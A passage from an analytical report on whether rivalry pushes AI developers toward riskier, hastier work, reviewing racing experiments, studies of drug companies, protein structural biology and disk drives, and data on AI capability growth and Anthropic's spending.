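The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient is about 0.61, which means that the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. (This figure is for players who had themselves just played Safe.)

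The payoffs within a round cannot explain this response, because choosing Unsafe earned an extra 1.4 points whatever the opponent did (2.4 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 0.6). Players must have been reacting to the contest for the prize or to the opponent's conduct itself. The researchers note that the pattern resembles tit-for-tat, where a player copies the other's last move, which is common in repeated games without a race. Such retaliation still counts toward the rival effect.

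It is less certain that the opponent's move caused the response, because the moves were not assigned at random. A player who kept choosing Unsafe may have provoked the opponent into doing the same, so the opponent's moves would predict the player's next choice without causing it. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. The preregistered model, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (an odds ratio of about 1.3) and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). That model may remove some real influence, since two players who provoke each other raise their pair's general level. A cleaner test would use a scripted opponent with randomly chosen moves.

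The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the summed coefficients suggest that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

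### Why winners took more risks than losers

The rules guarantee that winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, and every Unsafe move adds an extra half step, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins. The difference is therefore not evidence against the idea that falling behind encourages risk.

Falling behind affects when players take risks. Suppose Anna chooses Unsafe for three rounds while Ben chooses Safe, which puts Anna ahead by 4.5 steps to 3. Anna then relaxes and plays Safe twice, while Ben plays Unsafe twice to catch up. Anna wins by 6.5 steps to 6. She took more risks overall, with three Unsafe moves to Ben's two, but Ben took risks only when he was behind.

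The same confusion could arise with real companies. A leading developer with a poor safety record may have got ahead by skimping on safety, so its record would not show how it would react to being overtaken.

### What the experiment leaves out

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment did not measure the effect of having one. Suppose a control group played alone, earned 1 point for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe round, and received the prize just for finishing. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, a player who always chose Safe would earn 109 points. One who always chose Unsafe would earn 118 but, in the 10% group, would have a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, for an average of 106. A player who wanted the most money would therefore choose Safe in all three groups. Real people would probably still choose Unsafe sometimes, out of confusion,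 boredom or a liking for danger. Without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play in the actual experiment came from rivalry.

The risk was also private, which rules out neglect of danger to others as an explanation for players' Unsafe choices. But it made losing unusually safe, since the setback applied only to winners and players who tied. In the paper's model of the 90% group, the best strategy against an Unsafe opponent is to stay half a step behind and avoid the risk. An AI developer that falls behind has no such protection if the leader's system causes a disaster.

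Finally, one person choosing between two buttons for a few pounds is a poor stand-in for a company, which has investors, regulators and safety staff who can object. The experiment shows at most that people can respond to a rival's risk-taking when the technology is fixed, and it can't be used to estimate how strongly AI developers respond.

### Experiments that made competition stronger

Economists have run similar games about research spending, and in some they varied the strength of competition while keeping the cost of research the same. Players in these games make no choice about safety, so the results bear only on whether competition speeds up research.

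In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paired students in Zurich to play two firms that could invest in a chance to move up one technological level. The firm ahead earned 200 points a period and the firm behind earned nothing. Firms at the same level earned 100 points each in the "no competition" condition and nothing in the "full competition" condition. The experimenters assigned starting positions at random and compared players' first investments.

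| Starting position | Immediate gain from moving up, no competition | Immediate gain from moving up, full competition | Change in investment under full competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 100 points | 200 points | 28% to 35% higher |
| Behind the rival | 100 points | 0 points | 20% to 42% lower |

The ranges cover games that players expected to be short and games they expected to be long. Fiercer competition made tied firms move faster to escape it, but it discouraged firms that were behind, because catching up would only put them in a market where nobody earned anything. In a second experiment, with 118 students and 50 periods, the leading firm ended at an average level of 13.5 under full competition and 11.7 with no competition, so competition sped up overall progress by about 15%.

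This is causal evidence that rivalry can affect speed when the technology is fixed, but the size of the effect is little guide to AI. Even under "no competition", a second player could pull ahead. A leading firm earned 200 points however advanced it was, so progress was useful only for getting or staying ahead of the other firm. As in the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lone firm would have had nothing to gain by hurrying.

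Adding rivals can have a different effect from making one rival more threatening. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds in which each contestant in a one-period patent race invested less as the number of contestants grew, but total investment rose. Adding firms can therefore speed up an industry as a whole even if each firm slows down.

### Do players who fall behind try harder?

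In most patent-race experiments, players who fall behind do not try harder than the leaders. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), 94 people raced in pairs to collect 16 points of knowledge, choosing an effort of 0, 1 or 2 each round. Average effort was about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. Some of this gap arises because people who invest little tend to fall behind. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), which did not vary competition, found a weaker pattern. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the results gave only limited support to the theory it tested.

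These findings seem to conflict with the suggestion that players take more risks when they are behind. A likely reason is that followers in a patent race have to pay for their effort and get nothing back if they lose. In the game with Safe and Unsafe moves, a player who is losing gives up nothing by choosing Unsafe, because it pays more immediately and the setback never applies to losers. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of other contests in which people choose how much risk to take, people often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning. An AI company that fell behind might therefore stop trying to outspend the leader and still be tempted to skip safety tests.

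### Changing the technology as well as the competition

In *R&D Productivity And The Nexus Between Product Substitutability And Innovation*, Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi (2021) varied both competition and technical opportunity, which are hard to separate in AI. In their experiment, 256 students in Southampton each played one of two competing firms. To increase technical opportunity for half of the students, the researchers made any given chance of a successful innovation cost them a fifth as much as it cost the rest. They varied competition by changing how easily customers could switch between the two firms' products. Easier switching strengthened competition and lowered the profits of firms that were level with each other. Each student chose an investment from 0 to 80, equal to the percentage chance of success.

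Level firms with costly research and the weakest competition invested about 45. The other combinations compare with that figure as follows.

| Investment by level firms | Costly research | Cheap research |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest competition | About 45 | About 13 higher |
| Strongest competition | About 13 higher | About 10 higher |

Stronger competition and cheaper research each raised investment by about 13 points on their own, but together they raised it by only about 10. Whichever change comes first therefore accounts for the whole increase, and the second adds nothing measurable. A possible explanation, from the researchers' model, is that when research is cheap, the rival will probably succeed too. A firm's own success then often only keeps it level with the rival, which is worth little when competition is strong. Firms that started behind invested less under stronger competition whether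 research was cheap or costly.

If AI worked the same way, rivals might add little to the pace because the technology is so productive. This is the reverse of the link in Gan's model, where a bigger prize strengthens the race. With only 32 students in each combination of cost and competition, the experiment is too small to settle the matter. When research was cheap, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 14 points under the strongest competition to a rise of about 9. The researchers' model also predicts almost no effect in that case only for the payoffs they chose. The experiment does show that findings about rivalry in a field where research is costly may not apply where it is cheap.

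### Competition and moral behaviour

None of these experiments included both a safety choice and a group without competition. The nearest substitute is *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), for which independent teams designed experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. The researchers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the competitive or control version of one of 45 designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

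The effect of competition varied so much between designs that the average poorly predicts the effect in any one of them. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, including the one with Safe and Unsafe moves, could therefore be misleading about competition in general.

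One team's results suggest that losing may affect honesty more than competing does. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, the team reported that people who lost a number-guessing game became 0.34 standard deviations more dishonest, while winners did not change. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages worse conduct, but the result, too, came from an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when the team wrote the article.

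## Drug research and structural biology: two fields where the explanations were separated

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't hold the technology constant, so they have to use statistics afterwards to separate the effects of rivalry from those of technical opportunity. Economists have tried this in two fields and reached seemingly opposite answers. Drug companies' research budgets showed little sign of a race, while biologists who work out the shapes of proteins did hastier and poorer work where they faced more competition.

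### Why two firms' budgets can move together

Suppose two firms each set their research budget equal to the opportunity in their field plus a private element, such as a new manager's enthusiasm. Over the years, opportunity has a variance (a measure of spread) of 4, and each private element varies independently with a variance of 1. Each budget then has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the shared opportunity, so the budgets have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8, even though neither firm pays attention to the other.

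Pure rivalry can produce the same correlation. Suppose the firms share no opportunity, but each adds b dollars to its budget for every dollar the other spends. The correlation is then 2b/(1 + b²), which is also 0.8 when b is 0.5, or 50 cents per dollar. A researcher who has only the two budgets cannot tell these cases apart.

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they resemble each other or face the same conditions. Manski compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to tell from the movements alone which causes the other.

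An event that affects only one firm would show whether budgets move together because of rivalry or shared opportunity. If the first firm receives a windfall and spends an extra $1 million on research, the second firm's budget stays the same under shared opportunity. Under rivalry, if each firm matches half of the other's increase, the second firm adds $500,000, the first responds, and their budgets end up about $1.33 million and $0.67 million higher. Such events are rare, so researchers more often measure opportunity and check whether budgets still move together when it stays the same.

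This check depends on measuring opportunity accurately. If the measure contains random error with a variance of 1, controlling for it lowers the correlation between the two indifferent firms from 0.8 only to 0.44. The remaining correlation would look like rivalry but come from opportunity the researcher had failed to measure. Controls can also remove too much. A researcher who measured opportunity by counting every firm's patents would treat some of the effects of a race as opportunity.

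Controlling for technological opportunity has overturned results before. In a 2006 review of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert describes a 1985 study by Levin and colleagues, who at first found that research was most intense in industries where the four largest firms held 50% to 60% of the market. When they added eight measures of technological opportunity and of how well firms can keep the profits from an invention, the statistical significance of market concentration fell sharply, while the new measures remained significant.

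### Ten drug companies

Economists have often cited the drug industry as a prime example of racing. If the first company to find a drug takes the whole market, each company has a reason to outspend the others, and they may all spend more than they would like. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this idea with more than 17 years of internal records from ten major drug companies.

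The records gave spending and results for each research programme, such as a search for drugs against a particular disease. A company's total budget would have been much less useful, because the company might respond to a rival's work on heart drugs by spending much more on its own and cutting its cancer research to pay for it, which would leave the total unchanged.

Programme spending was only very weakly correlated across companies, and even this did not hold up once Cockburn and Henderson included measures of technological opportunity. They concluded that the pattern fits companies responding separately to the same changes in demand and science. To catch departures from companies' settled habits, they also looked at changes in spending and at a measure of "news" in spending, but neither was correlated across companies. Spending depended much more on the particular company and its past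 spending.

The companies' results were also evidence against a winner-take-all race, in which a rival's discovery leaves less for everyone else to find. Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which they interpreted as companies learning from one another. Their companion paper, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, also found that such spillovers between companies may play a major role in raising productivity. But the reflection problem applies here too, because a fertile field would make every company more productive even if they learned nothing from each other.

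The study is good evidence against a tit-for-tat race, in which each company matches its rivals' spending. It is weaker evidence against racing in general, as Cockburn and Henderson acknowledged, because theories of strategic competition allow for many different patterns of spending. For example, if rivalry led each company to spend an extra $20 million a year on a programme, this method would miss it, because adding the same amount to every budget leaves the correlations unchanged. Responses could also cancel out if companies level with a rival push harder while those that have fallen behind give up, as the students in the Zurich experiment did. And a response spread over several years would be hard to detect in budgets that change so slowly.

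The study covers only drug discovery, the search for promising compounds. Cockburn and Henderson warned that competition may work differently in development, when companies test those compounds in patients. The study therefore can't show whether rivals make drug companies less careful.

### Why promising projects attract hurried work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied haste and quality instead of spending. In their model, two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, and more investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who starts successfully then chooses how long to work before publishing. The result is worth P × Q(m), where P is the project's potential and Q(m) is the quality of the work, from 0 to 1, after m years. The first to publish gets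 more credit than the runner-up.

A scientist with no possible rival would stop when further improvement no longer made up for the delay. Opportunity alone never causes haste in the model, because doubling the project's potential, P, doubles both the gain from better work and the loss from waiting, which leaves the best time to stop unchanged.

A possible rival makes researchers hurry, because every extra month adds to the risk of coming second. In this invented example, quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), waiting reduces the payoff by 10% a year, and the runner-up gets half as much credit as the winner. If there is a rival, they may have started up to a year earlier or later.

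| Chance that a rival has started | Time the scientist spends | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 89% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 80% |

Scientists invest more in starting promising projects, so those projects are more likely to have rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will finish the most promising projects soonest and do them worst. In the model, a project's promise causes haste only by attracting rivals.

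### Measuring importance, competition and quality

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed a field where quality is separate from importance. They chose structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Scientists usually grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays off it and fit an atomic model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time growing crystals or adjusting the atomic model tends to give a better structure. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

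The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists can't inflate them. Three of these make up Hill and Stein's quality index.

- Resolution is the smallest distance that the X-ray data can distinguish.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist sets aside and does not use to build it. A perfect fit scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
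- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unrealistic angle, which usually means an error in the model.

Importance was harder to measure, because the number of citations a paper receives depends partly on how good the work is and how famous its authors are. Hill and Stein therefore predicted citations in the first three years from facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. The prediction accounted for only about 18% of the variation in citation rank. But a team's haste or carelessness can't change any of those facts, so the measure of opportunity is separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

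A project counted as a race if a second team had already deposited a nearly identical structure when the first team's became public. About 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories met this definition. It includes only races that were close at the end.

Among those structures, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential proteins were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists also went from X-ray data to deposit about two and a half months sooner, or 11% faster, for the high-potential proteins, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

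These differences fit the model, but they could also arise if promising proteins are harder to solve or if careless scientists are drawn to famous problems. Controlling for protein size reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. The same scientist's work was also worse on promising proteins than on others, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. Neither check rules out the possibility that important proteins are harder to solve in some other, unmeasured way.

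### Scientists who had less reason to be first

The key comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments funded to solve a wide variety of protein structures so that later ones would be easier. These groups used the same X-ray method as other scientists but cared less about being first. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. Nobody can observe ordinary laboratories with the same technology and less competition, but these groups are the closest substitute in the data.

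If quality fell with potential only because promising proteins are harder, it should fall just as steeply in both groups. The table applies Hill and Stein's estimates to the same gap in potential as before.

| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | Structural genomics groups | Other scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
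| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

Scientists in the genomics groups spent longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time. On unpromising proteins, where there was little competition, both produced structures of similar quality.

The comparison also gives a range for how much competition contributes. If the 0.26 decline in the genomics groups comes entirely from hidden difficulty, competition accounts for the remaining 0.39 of the 0.65, or 60%. But these groups published some papers, so they may have raced a little too. If racing explains their whole decline, competition accounts for all of the 0.65. Hill and Stein prefer the 60% figure and describe it as probably conservative.

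To detect racing, it is more useful to look at how each group's pace changed as competition increased than at which group was faster. The genomics groups finished their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't stop to write a paper. Comparing speed alone would have wrongly suggested that they were the ones racing.

The lower figure still depends on the assumption that hidden difficulty rises with a protein's potential in the same way for the genomics groups and ordinary laboratories. That may not hold, because the genomics groups had larger teams and solved smaller, less studied proteins. If promising proteins were especially hard for ordinary laboratories for some reason other than competition, the comparison would overstate the effect of competition.

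Human proteins provide another check, because they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other organisms and, if anything, slightly simpler. Hill and Stein estimate that this much extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. They assume that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition, but a scientist might also hurry because a human protein is medically urgent. This evidence is therefore weaker than the comparison with the genomics groups.

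### Changing the rival and nothing else

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey experiment, which avoids the problem of hidden difficulty. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told it would appear in a leading journal put the chance of a competing team at 72%, compared with 57% among those told it would appear in a middling one.

In a separate question, some respondents read that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others read that almost certainly nobody was. Those told about a rival team expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as reviewing their code, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the most substantial checks, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

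Competition therefore shortened the planned work by about a third but barely changed which checks scientists planned to do. A rival can affect speed much more than care, even in the same people. The index records whether a scientist would do a check, not how thoroughly, so it may miss some of the lost quality. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

The answers were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the biologists who received the survey completed it. But Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other sciences, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses in all. Competition shortened the time respondents expected the work to take in every field, and it lowered the index of checks in ten of eleven groups. Structural biology was unusual mainly in how strongly a project's promise raised the expected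 competition.

### What the haste cost

A rushed structure may still be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug from it takes more precision. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed a suggested resolution threshold for drug design, and about 45% missed the R-free threshold.

Later scientists repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins' structures again. This takes a lot of extra work because they usually have to start almost from scratch. In Hill and Stein's example, a team could produce a good structure in a year. If it rushes and publishes a poorer one after six months, a second team needs a full year to produce the good one, which then takes eighteen months of work in total.

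Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one. They counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeats, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat, and tried costs from $80,000 to $160,000. This gives a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure favors the racing explanation because it includes every repeat, whether or not quality improved. Scientists may also solve a protein again because their equipment has improved. However, the estimate leaves out the harm from waiting an average of 3.1 years for someone to improve a structure.

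Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this waste. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams usually left that protein alone. In Hill and Stein's model, such a rule works well because competition is useful only for getting a project started. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

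### Why both studies can be right

Cockburn and Henderson asked whether companies spend more when their rivals do, while Hill and Stein asked whether scientists finish sooner and do worse work when they expect a rival. These responses can occur separately, since a team can publish six months early without changing its budget.

A measure of investment can miss the effects of a race, as it does in structural biology. From the least to the most promising proteins, the number of scientists working on each structure rose only from 4.5 to about 4.75, while quality fell by more than half a standard deviation. The number of scientists is a crude measure of investment. Similarly, AI developers' budgets could closely follow opportunity while pressure from rivals determines how long they test a model before releasing it.

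The rewards also differ. Two teams solving the same protein structure compete for a single discovery, and the runner-up gets less credit. A drug programme can produce several useful compounds, and a company can learn from a rival's success. An AI developer may resemble a drug company while it looks for better training methods, and a structural biology team when a competitor is about to match its finished model.

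### Disk drives, where firms did respond

Investment and innovation can also show signs of racing. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied makers of computer disk drives and found that firms behind the leader innovated more, after controlling for technological opportunity, financial constraints and the turnover of firms. The incentive was that the firm with the densest storage could take significant market share from its competitors, according to *is ai like disk drives*, a forum post about whether AI companies might behave in the same way.

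Trailing firms might innovate more because catching up is easier than going further than anyone else has. Lerner's best evidence against this explanation is that the pattern was weaker in two cases where rivalry should matter less, among firms that made drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. Catching up should be just as easy for a firm that makes drives for itself, so the weaker pattern suggests that rivalry explains part of the difference. These firms serve as a comparison, like the structural genomics groups, though they may also differ from other drive makers in ways unrelated to rivalry.

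Established firms also have a reason to hold back whether or not they are ahead in a race, because a new product takes sales from their old one. Using data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, Igami (2013) estimated that this explains at least 51% of how much later established firms adopted new technology than new entrants did. The established firms were slow even though they had strong reasons to move before their rivals. Some of the difference between leaders and followers in Lerner's study could have the same cause.

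Disk drive firms that fell behind increased their efforts, while most players who fell behind in laboratory patent races cut back. Different rewards may explain this, since a drive maker that lost one round could still profit from the next, but a laboratory race had only one prize. AI developers release a new generation of models every few months, so the disk drive industry is probably the better guide to AI.

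### What the same designs would need in AI

To repeat the drug study, a researcher would need many years of data on AI developers' spending by project, such as coding or video models. Companies' public accounts mostly give totals, which would hide a shift from one kind of model to another. The researcher would also need a measure of opportunity that developers' own behaviour can't change. Existing estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper and more capable come from models that developers have already released. If a race makes companies release sooner or cut their prices, those estimates will partly measure the race rather than opportunity. The speed and price of chips that manufacturers have announced but not yet delivered would come closer to the measure Hill and Stein had, although they wouldn't capture new training methods.

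AI has only a partial measure of quality. Outside evaluators test some models for dangerous abilities, and some developers publish their own safety results, but AI has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure in the same way, including those deposited before scoring began. Ordinary benchmarks measure a model's abilities, so they would not show how carefully its developer looked for dangers.

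The comparison group is the hardest to find. Universities and charities have less reason to fear losing customers, but they generally can't afford to train frontier models, so they aren't working with the same technology. A large publicly funded laboratory with frontier computing power and no products to sell would be a much better match, but none exists. Lerner's study suggests a comparison within companies instead, between the models they sell and the models they build only for their own staff. This would be imperfect because an internal model that speeds up a company's research also helps it compete with its rivals.

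Hill and Stein's survey would be much easier to copy, because it needs neither an archive nor a comparison group. A researcher could ask safety staff at AI companies how long they would test a new model, after telling a random half that a rival will release a similar one next month and the other half that no rival will do so for at least a year. The answers would show only what people expect to do. The scenarios would also need careful wording, since staff might learn something about the technology from the news of a rival's model.

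## Investment, returns and the value of being first

AI developers' spending would be a sign of a race only if it exceeded what the technology justified on its own. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much spending the technology justifies, but there are good measures of how fast it is improving and how much money it brings in.

### How quickly the technology is improving

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures. The best explanation was a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several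 other training changes came within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not say exactly which one was responsible.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may have got the same technique working later. If so, Anthropic's pace in between depended more on what it knew how to do than on how much it wanted to keep up.

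The cost of a given result is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

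Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. But he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

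Early releases and price cuts prompted by rivals may have inflated these measures. Retraining old and new designs on the same budget can avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the saving in computing power needed to reach the same capability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it by combining public training recipes and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget they tried, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. These multiply to about 44 over six years, or a factor of roughly 1.9 a year.

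That is much slower than the fall in prices, partly because it leaves out cheaper chips and all training after the first stage. The models were also tiny by commercial standards. But companies' pricing and release dates can't affect the result. Rivalry could affect it only indirectly, if competition made companies look harder for the ideas that later became public.

### Why developers expected more computing power to pay

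The belief that buying more computing power is worthwhile comes largely from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as they use more computing power in training. If every tenfold increase cut the loss by 10%, for example, a loss of 1 would fall to 0.9 with ten times the computing power and to 0.81 with a hundred times. The returns diminish steeply but, unusually for research, a developer can predict them before paying for a large training run.

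This belief is years older than the commercial competition that followed ChatGPT. In Contrary Research's profile of Anthropic, one of the founders recalls that after making the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI believed that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better". At least some of the desire to spend heavily therefore came from the expected returns.

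Investors need to estimate financial returns, however, and a scaling law predicts only loss. Estimates of how much computing power contributes to progress also vary widely. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modeled long-run progress in AI as the product of computing power and researchers. In their formula, doubling the computing power while keeping the same researchers raises output by only about 15%. They based this figure on the share of research organisations' income that goes to wages, and such organisations may have little in common with OpenAI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula for software progress alone, in which the same doubling raises progress by about 37%. Calculations of how much a developer should spend will therefore differ greatly between the two figures.

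Tadepalli's formula shows how spending can rise sharply even without a rival. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. When AI tools make researchers more productive, the researchers have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more useful. Anthropic's tools may have had this effect. The company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported on an assessment by the independent evaluator METR. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if the extra computing power that Anthropic had reason to buy is counted.

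The formula gives the following changes in a developer's spending, assuming that the developer buys research chips until the last dollar spent brings back just one dollar, and that each unit of progress is worth a fixed amount of money.

| What changes | Spending on research computing |
|---|---|
| AI tools make researchers twice as productive | 2 times as high |
| Chips fall to half the price | 1.8 times as high |
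| Customers will pay 20% more for each unit of progress | 1.4 times as high |
| Fear of a rival makes each unit of progress worth 20% more to the developer | 1.4 times as high |

The last two rows are identical because the developer multiplies progress by its value, whatever the source of that value. The rival effect can therefore be large and still be undetectable from the developer's total spending.

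### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic has recently published unusually detailed accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth was about 47%, down from 144% the quarter before.

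Spending has grown just as sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). OpenAI's spending on them is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

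That commitment is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which would look reckless without further growth. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for one more year, the commitment would equal less than three years of revenue at the new rate. Whether a company expects that growth might therefore determine whether it signs such contracts, even if it has no competitors or many.

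The $5 billion of short-term computing is more informative than the total. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and it blamed the loss mainly on these expensive contracts. Customers wanted more than the company could supply. Earlier in 2026, Second Thoughts described how demand for computing power was outrunning supply and Anthropic was tightening its usage limits. A seller with no rivals could have let some customers wait for cheaper capacity. Anthropic's customers could go to OpenAI instead, so part of the premium it paid for immediate capacity may be due to competition. Part of the premium would have made sense even without rivals, because some customers who have to wait never buy.

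### Would one owner spend as much?

Economists can test whether competition makes firms invest too much by asking whether a single owner of all the firms would spend less. That owner would gain nothing by moving customers from one firm to another, but would benefit when one firm's ideas helped the others. Competing firms ignore that benefit.

In an invented example, a developer considers spending another $10 billion.

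| Gain, in billions of dollars | The developer alone | One owner of every developer, if few ideas leak | One owner of every developer, if many ideas leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from new customers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Profit from rivals' customers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit to other developers | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| Worth spending $10 billion? | Yes | No | Yes |

The developer goes ahead and gains the same revenue whether few or many ideas leak, but it spends more than a single owner would only if few leak. High revenue alongside high spending therefore isn't enough to identify a race, since the accounts don't show how much of the revenue would otherwise have gone to a competitor. A loss isn't enough either, because a young monopoly may also spend years building before it earns anything.

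The test only approximates what the same developer would do with slower rivals. A single owner could sell its improvements to every developer's customers, which is a reason to invest more. It would also have more old products to protect, a concern that held back established disk drive makers.

Nobody seems to have estimated what a single owner of the AI industry would spend. The closest work is GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, in which one planner divides the whole economy's output between consumption and investment. Under the default settings, the planner invests far more in AI than companies were investing. This suggests that the value of AI to everyone could justify total spending. But the planner counts all of that value, including benefits customers don't pay for, while a monopolist would count only its own profit. Actual spending could therefore be well below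 what the planner would choose and still well above what a monopolist would choose. A planner who also counted the danger of moving quickly would invest less.

Executives' explanations of their spending are just as ambiguous. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much, partly because Google could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere. That reasoning would make sense for either a monopolist with a promising technology or a company afraid of losing its customers.

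Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to describing a race in a Bloomberg interview that month. He thought many companies might be overbuilding, but he considered the spending rational because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. However, "behind" could mean behind what the technology makes possible, rather than behind a rival. An executive would give much better evidence of a race by naming a rival and saying how the company's plans depend on it, for example that the company would build half as many data centres if OpenAI stopped training new models.

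### Do launches take customers from rivals?

In a commercial race, arriving first must take something from the others, or the developers must at least think it does. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked for such losses among phone users. They followed the apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and compared the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. The total number of daily users rose every time, by about 13.7% on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI launched o3.

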